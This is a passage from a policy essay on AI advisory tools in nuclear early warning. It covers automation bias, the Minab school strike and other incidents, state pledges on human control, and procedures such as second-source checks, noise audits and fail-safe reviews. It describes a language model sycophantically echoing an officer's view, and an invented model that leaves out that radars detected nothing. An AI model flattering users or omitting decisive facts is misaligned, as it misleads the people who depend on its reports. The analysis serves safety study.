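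At its extreme, this selective trust would make the tool useless. Officers who accepted its advice only when it agreed with them would always keep their own answers. They would make 100 errors, the same as without the tool (bottom row of the invented table), but would probably feel more certain.

A language model could make this worse by flattering the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with an officer 95% of the time when the officer is right and 80% of the time when the officer is wrong. If the officer is 70% sure, the model's agreement should raise that confidence only to about 73%, while its disagreement should lower it to about 37%. The model's rare disagreement is its most informative output, but selective trust would lead the officer to disregard it.

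A small workshop like this can show that a problem is plausible and worth testing, but not how common it is. Pogrebna and Paul don't report how many people took part or how their decisions differed between rounds. Even if three of four groups had shown selective trust, the true share among similar groups could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Every group also did the rounds in the same order, so any improvement in the third round could have come from practice. Much of the evidence is participants' opinions about what real leaders would do, not records of what the participants did. A larger experiment could randomly make the AI agree or disagree with each person's first answer and count how often people change their minds.

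### Vincennes, Patriot and Minab

People often use three military disasters to illustrate these errors, but the machine's part in them is less clear than the retellings imply.

In 1988 the USS Vincennes, which had an advanced combat system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. On that account, it is a case of algorithm aversion. But they give it a single sentence, which doesn't make clear whether Aegis labelled the plane as an airliner or only displayed data that pointed to one. If it only displayed the data, the crew misread their instruments rather than overruling a machine's conclusion. Either way, people made the final, mistaken judgement.

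In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, faults in Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friend from enemy helped to cause both accidents. They also blame human failures and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. It is hard to say how much of this was automation bias, because a crew following that practice may have been doing what the organisation expected. Kahn and colleagues say more generally that if staff trust an algorithm more than it deserves because they are following procedures, the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedures.

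Much less is public about the strike on the elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting, says that an investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved. In late October the Pentagon had not published its findings, and the role of AI was unresolved. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the American military had not officially acknowledged responsibility as of September.

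The best-supported explanation for the Minab school strike is old data. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, writes that the site had changed but the military had not updated its intelligence record. Bloomberg reported that Maven, the American military's AI targeting system, had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays Bloomberg's reporting that officials involved in the unreleased review cited outdated intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, though the newsletter's headline mentions only AI.

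David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that would not rule out automation bias, which requires a person to accept the machine's output. The missing facts are what that person saw, how long they had, and whether they could check the target against anything newer than the record Maven had used. Without them, nobody can say whether Maven introduced an error or passed on one that human analysts would also have made. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not ensure control when AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

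US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has since tightened its targeting procedures and is using more AI to verify intelligence. The new checks could help if they use fresh images, but they will probably confirm the same mistakes if they search the same old records.

Like the nuclear near misses, these cases are a biased sample, so they cannot show which error is more common.

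### Testing the officer and the tool together

A trial should give the same cases to officers alone, the tool alone and officers with the tool, under realistic time limits. The trial needs to include enough of the tool's errors to measure how often officers catch them. If the tool errs ten times and officers catch six, their true catch rate could be from about 26% to 88%. In the invented example, officers needed to catch more than 38% of the errors to help, so this result would not show whether they did.

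Testers could get more errors by planting them, but officers who meet a planted error every few minutes will probably become suspicious and do better than on an ordinary shift. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A fairer trial would spread a few errors over many shifts and officers. If the tool errs 1% of the time, the trial would need about 5,000 cases to include 50 errors.

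Some of those cases should be simulated attacks in which the tool gives no advice. Neither aircraft experiment could measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. If the tool is a language model, testers should also repeat some cases, with the officer telling it that the attack is real in one run, telling it that the attack is false in another, and giving no opinion in a third. If its assessment follows the officer's opinion, its agreement is very weak evidence that the officer is right.

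## Setting rules and procedures for human control

A trial can show whether officers use a tool well, but someone still has to write the rules for using it. Most nuclear-armed states have started with a very broad promise that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. A state could keep that promise and still let software choose what its officers and leaders see.

### What governments have promised

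Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made official statements about human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

| State | Main statement | Does it cover the information behind a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (2026) | Yes |
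| Britain and France | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (2022) | Yes |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" of decisions on nuclear use, and endorsed a 2024 summit text with the British and French wording | Yes, through the summit text |
| China | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024) | No |
| India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" (2026) | No |
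| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026) | Unclear |

The word "informing" in the pledge by Britain, France and the United States matters most for advisory tools, because it extends the pledge to whatever a leader reads before deciding. Saltini and Pan (2024) write in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that the statement Presidents Biden and Xi made in Lima on 16 November 2024 echoes this pledge. But the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either president could use a tool that misled him about an attack without breaching it.

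Russia's sentence describes current practice and is not quite a promise, which may be why some analysts say Russia has made no commitment. Russia has also objected to including terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law does not define them. This objection would suit a state that wants no limits, but it is correct. Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) that states have no shared understanding of "human control" or "human-in-the-loop".

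American law adds little so far. In the defence act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions. That policy covers how people carry out an order, not the warning that led to it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). For autonomous weapons and military AI in general, the draft would require ways for operators to step in, a fallback to manual control, records of how software selected targets, and a central store of data on failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work in realistic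 conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

The House text of the bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dates from 8 December, so anyone relying on the Senate's ban should check that it is in the version that becomes law. Even if it is, the ban would not affect a tool that summarises warnings, because such a tool does not decide whether to launch.

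### The United Nations and the NPT conference

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution, which is not binding, "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that start a decision on nuclear use on their own, and to report voluntarily on how they carry out these policies.

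The resolution received 118 votes in favour and 9 against at the United Nations, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

Three governments voted against the resolution even though its demand was close to their own pledge. One reason may be its scope, since it covers the whole command system and ties human control to the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons. The American delegation also complained that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The votes suggest that these states want to interpret their pledges themselves, but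 do not show that they have abandoned them.

A similar attempt failed at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT). Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that proposals for human control of nuclear command at first had unusually broad support. One draft called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control". Hassan Elbahtimy writes in *One Day To Go* that the next draft replaced this with a general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of new technologies. InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed the wording on AI, even though its report to the conference stressed human judgement. The delegates agreed on no text, for the third conference in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*.

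### Who decides what the decider sees

The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop" describes a weapon that needs an operator to select and authorise each target. That definition is hard to apply to informing a president. An analyst who reads every sensor report and writes a summary is clearly in the loop, but arguably so is one who has five seconds to forward a summary written by software.

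According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, the phrase "human in the loop" has historically meant that a person would "verify and analyze the information" from the command system, as well as make the launch decision. If software takes over the verifying and analysing, a state has given up part of human control in that older, more demanding sense.

Suppose a tool gives a president three sentences about a suspected attack and leaves out that the radars have detected nothing. The president reads them, consults his advisers and orders a launch, which crews carry out. Because people made the decision and executed it, the state could claim to have kept even the broadest promise in the table.

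Software already does some of this work. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes Admiral Correll of STRATCOM, who told the House in March that AI is "now integral" to the command's mission and helps to analyse and interpret data. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. He calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient. His organisation's fact sheet, last reviewed in July, adds that the major nuclear-armed states are not actively discussing how to apply the principle. For now, whoever buys a tool has to write the detailed rules.

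### Four steps during an alert

The eight steps below would give an officer using an advisory tool a real chance to disagree with it. The times are rough estimates for a duty officer and should be replaced with times measured in a rehearsal.

| Step | Time it takes during an alert | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the officer's own estimate first | 15 seconds | Indirect |
| 2. Show sources, confidence and the leading alternative | 20 seconds | Mixed |
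| 3. Require a physically separate second source | 1 minute for a call, 10 minutes or more for radar | Strong |
| 4. Name someone to argue the other side | 30 seconds | Weak |
| 5. Fix in advance what the tool may not do | None | Mostly reasoning |
| 6. Rehearse with the tool wrong and with it off | None | Small experiments |
| 7. Audit noise among officers | None | Good, but from other fields |
| 8. Keep logs | None, if automatic | Mostly reasoning |

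The officer looks at the sensor displays and enters a probability of attack before the tool shows its assessment. Participants in the European Leadership Network workshop tended to treat AI output as confirmation of what they already thought, and a written first estimate at least records what the officer thought before seeing the output. This could backfire, because people who have committed to an estimate may be less willing to change it. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no should help, since an officer can move from 15% to 25% without admitting a mistake.

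The tool's screen should show the source of each statement and the best competing explanation. Confidence scores need more care. Pogrebna and Paul report that graphs and sliders made the workshop's AI tool look credible even when participants couldn't follow its logic. One participant said "the AI gave us confidence". There is no record of nuclear attacks to check a confidence score against, so a count of independent sources would be less misleading.

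The requirement that a separate source confirm a warning has the best evidence, because direct sensor data exposed the NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980. "Physically separate" should mean a different sensor, communications line and software, so a second AI model reading the same feed does not qualify. The officer can send the report before radar data arrives, but it should state that only one source supports the warning and when data from the next is due.

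Naming someone in advance to raise objections should make objecting easier, because it is then part of that person's job. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Kennedy gave two men the job of challenging every proposal, and they had days to do it. A duty officer's colleague has time for perhaps one question, such as what else the officer would expect to see if the attack were real. The evidence for naming an objector is the well-known success of 1962 and some workshop discussion. Workshop participants said that objecting became socially harder once a group had settled on a view, and that people deferred to whoever spoke with confidence.

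### Four steps before and after

Kimball proposes keeping early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority and keeping AI out of the selection of nuclear targets, including new targets chosen during a war. Physical separation is more reliable than a software instruction, which a later update can change. Written limits on an advisory tool could also forbid it to recommend a response, change an alert level or send an assessment past the duty officer. These limits take no time to apply in a crisis, though they may give up some of the speed the supplier promised.

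Unal and colleagues recommend training officers to recognise their own biases. This is a start, but having them rehearse with a tool that makes planted errors is more specific and probably more useful. Tao's small experiment suggests that people become more careful after seeing a tool fail even once. The planted errors should still be rare and unannounced, or officers will learn to ignore the tool. Crews should also work whole shifts with the tool off, to keep up their skills and to find out whether they can still work without it.

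A noise audit gives several officers the same simulated cases separately and measures how much their answers differ. In an invented example, five officers look at the same screen and put the chance of attack at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. The average is 27%, and the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the answers, is about 20 percentage points. The auditor can calculate this without knowing the right answer, so noise is one of the few things a warning centre can measure without a real attack.

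If the designers built the case so that the evidence supports 10%, the auditor can measure bias too. It is 27 − 10 = 17 points. The average squared error is the sum of the two parts:

bias² + noise² = 17² + 20.4² = 289 + 416 = 705

The auditor then shows the tool's assessment to five similar officers, who answer 38%, 40%, 40%, 41% and 41%. The noise has almost disappeared, but the average is 40%, so the bias is 30 points and the squared error rises to about 901. The officers now agree more but are less accurate, so a commander who checked only their agreement would wrongly conclude that the tool had helped.

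Logs should record what the screen showed, the officer's first and final estimates, and the time of each. Investigators would need these records to find out whether a tool had misled someone or repeated an error that people had already made. An office outside the command should keep a copy, because logs are easy to lose, as the destroyed records of Carter's 1977 drill show.

### Fail-safe reviews

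The people who run a warning centre cannot judge its procedure very well, because they may share its blind spots. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams calls on every nuclear-armed state to hold independent, periodic reviews of how its systems could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. She argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but neither assumption is safe for modern AI. She adds that the people who build AI models generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI, so a review team needs both kinds of expert.

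Williams also asks what human control means if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI has shortened the time to decide so much that they have to rely on them. A review could answer this for a particular system by timing the checks people actually make. Suppliers update their models often, so a review every few years would miss most changes, and a major update should trigger a smaller review.

The European Leadership Network's 2024 self-assessment framework gives reviewers a wider checklist that covers AI together with drones, anti-satellite weapons, deepfakes, cyberattacks and quantum technology, because several of them could affect the same decision. For example, a deepfake might enter an intelligence report just when a cyberattack has cut off the radar data that would have contradicted it. Someone who reviewed only the AI tool would miss that combination.

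Pogrebna and Paul's workshop used warnings based on this framework and divided a nuclear decision into four stages. They associate detection with false positives, interpretation with wrong models, deliberation with selective trust, and the final decision with errors of inference. Errors at each stage carry into the next. There are no measured results from the workshop, so the framework is better used as a list of questions than treated as a proven remedy.

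### An invented proposal

Suppose a company offers a warning centre a language model that reads satellite alerts, radar reports, equipment logs and intelligence notes. The model writes a three-sentence summary for the duty officer within five seconds. The company says this will save 90 seconds of reading. This example and its numbers are invented.

The reviewers first specify that the tool may summarise but may not recommend a response or send anything to the president's advisers. A fault tree then shows that the tool would receive radar and satellite data through the same processor, so one fault could corrupt both. The reviewers insist that officers keep a direct radar display.

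Next, the reviewers run the model 300 times on a recorded false alarm. In six runs, the summary leaves out that the radars have detected nothing. Even a 2% omission rate matters, because this is the fact most likely to stop a mistaken launch. They therefore ask for a fixed panel beside the summary, run by ordinary software, that always shows every sensor's status.

In a rehearsal, one satellite reports five missiles. The officer looks at the panel and enters a 15% chance of attack before the summary appears. The summary lists the satellite's detection of five launches, two agency reports that agree with it, and reflected sunlight as the leading alternative explanation. The source list shows that both agencies relied on the same satellite, so there is still only one source, and the officer stays at 15%.

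Without the list, the officer might have treated the two reports as independent evidence. If each report seemed to multiply the odds of an attack by five, the odds would have risen from 15:85 to 375:85, a probability of about 82%.

A colleague then asks what else they would expect to see in a real attack. The officer says that radar should detect any missiles in about eight minutes, and reports to headquarters, "One source, unconfirmed, about 15%. Radar due in eight minutes." Headquarters now knows how unsure the officer is, which it could not learn from Petrov's report of a malfunction. When the radar shows nothing, the chance of attack falls to about 0.2%, assuming the radar detects 99% of real attacks and repeats 1% of the satellite's false alarms.

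Recording the estimate, reading the sources and answering the colleague take 65 seconds, so the tool saves at most 25 seconds of the promised 90. Skipping the checks would save more time but make the summary much more dangerous. The reviewers should probably refuse live use for now and allow the model in exercises, where the centre can measure its errors and audit noise among the officers. The panel could go into service much sooner, because it needs no AI and fixes the worst fault found in the tests.

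### Checks take time, and promises are hard to verify

On Blair's timetable, warning teams have about three minutes between the first detection and their report, and 65 seconds is more than a third of that. Some commanders will say that a real attack leaves no time for a colleague's questions. The checks can run alongside precautions that crews can easily reverse, such as starting bomber engines, and several of them would be worth doing even without an AI tool. But an attack from a nearby submarine could land before a second source could provide any information. The procedure would then only make clear to the president how little anyone knew, without preventing a mistake. In a crisis that lasts days, each step could take an hour with almost no downside.

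States also can't easily tell whether other states keep their promises. Satellites can count missile launchers, but they can't show whether an officer reads a summary before forwarding it, and a state could change its software the day after an inspection. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that states should accept this difficulty and manage the risk partly through limits they impose on themselves.

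States have more reason to keep some limits than others. A country that requires a second source of information reduces its own risk of a disastrous mistake, whatever its rival does, so it has little reason to cheat. An aggressor, however, might gain from breaking a promise never to automate a threat. Kimball suggests that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a group of government experts on how they use AI. Governments could file false reports, but they would at least have to write down what they mean by human control.

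### Changing the deadline instead

The most serious objection is that all these steps are meant to improve a decision that nobody should have to make in minutes. The Arms Control Association and Kimball want nuclear-armed states to move away from postures of prompt retaliation. A president who would wait for an explosion before launching would not face a seven-minute deadline, and if nothing landed, that would be better evidence of a false alarm than any sensor or interface could provide. Podvig thinks Russia already waits for an explosion before launching.

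The change would have drawbacks. In a real attack, the country would have to rely mainly on its submarines to retaliate. If it had also taken missiles off alert, it might want to put them back on alert during a crisis, and its rival could read that as preparation for a strike. The rival also might not believe a promise to wait, though the promise would still protect the country that meant it.

Waiting would very likely reduce the danger of launching on a false alarm more than the whole procedure above. It would help much less in a slow crisis, where a leader might order first use because a tool's assessment of the adversary was wrong. The people who buy and run these tools can also adopt the procedure themselves, while only a government can change its alert posture.

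Officials may argue that better AI makes launch on warning safe enough to keep. Anyone judging a proposal to add AI advice should ask whether it depends on that argument, because even with a faster AI summary, the president still has only a few minutes to decide.
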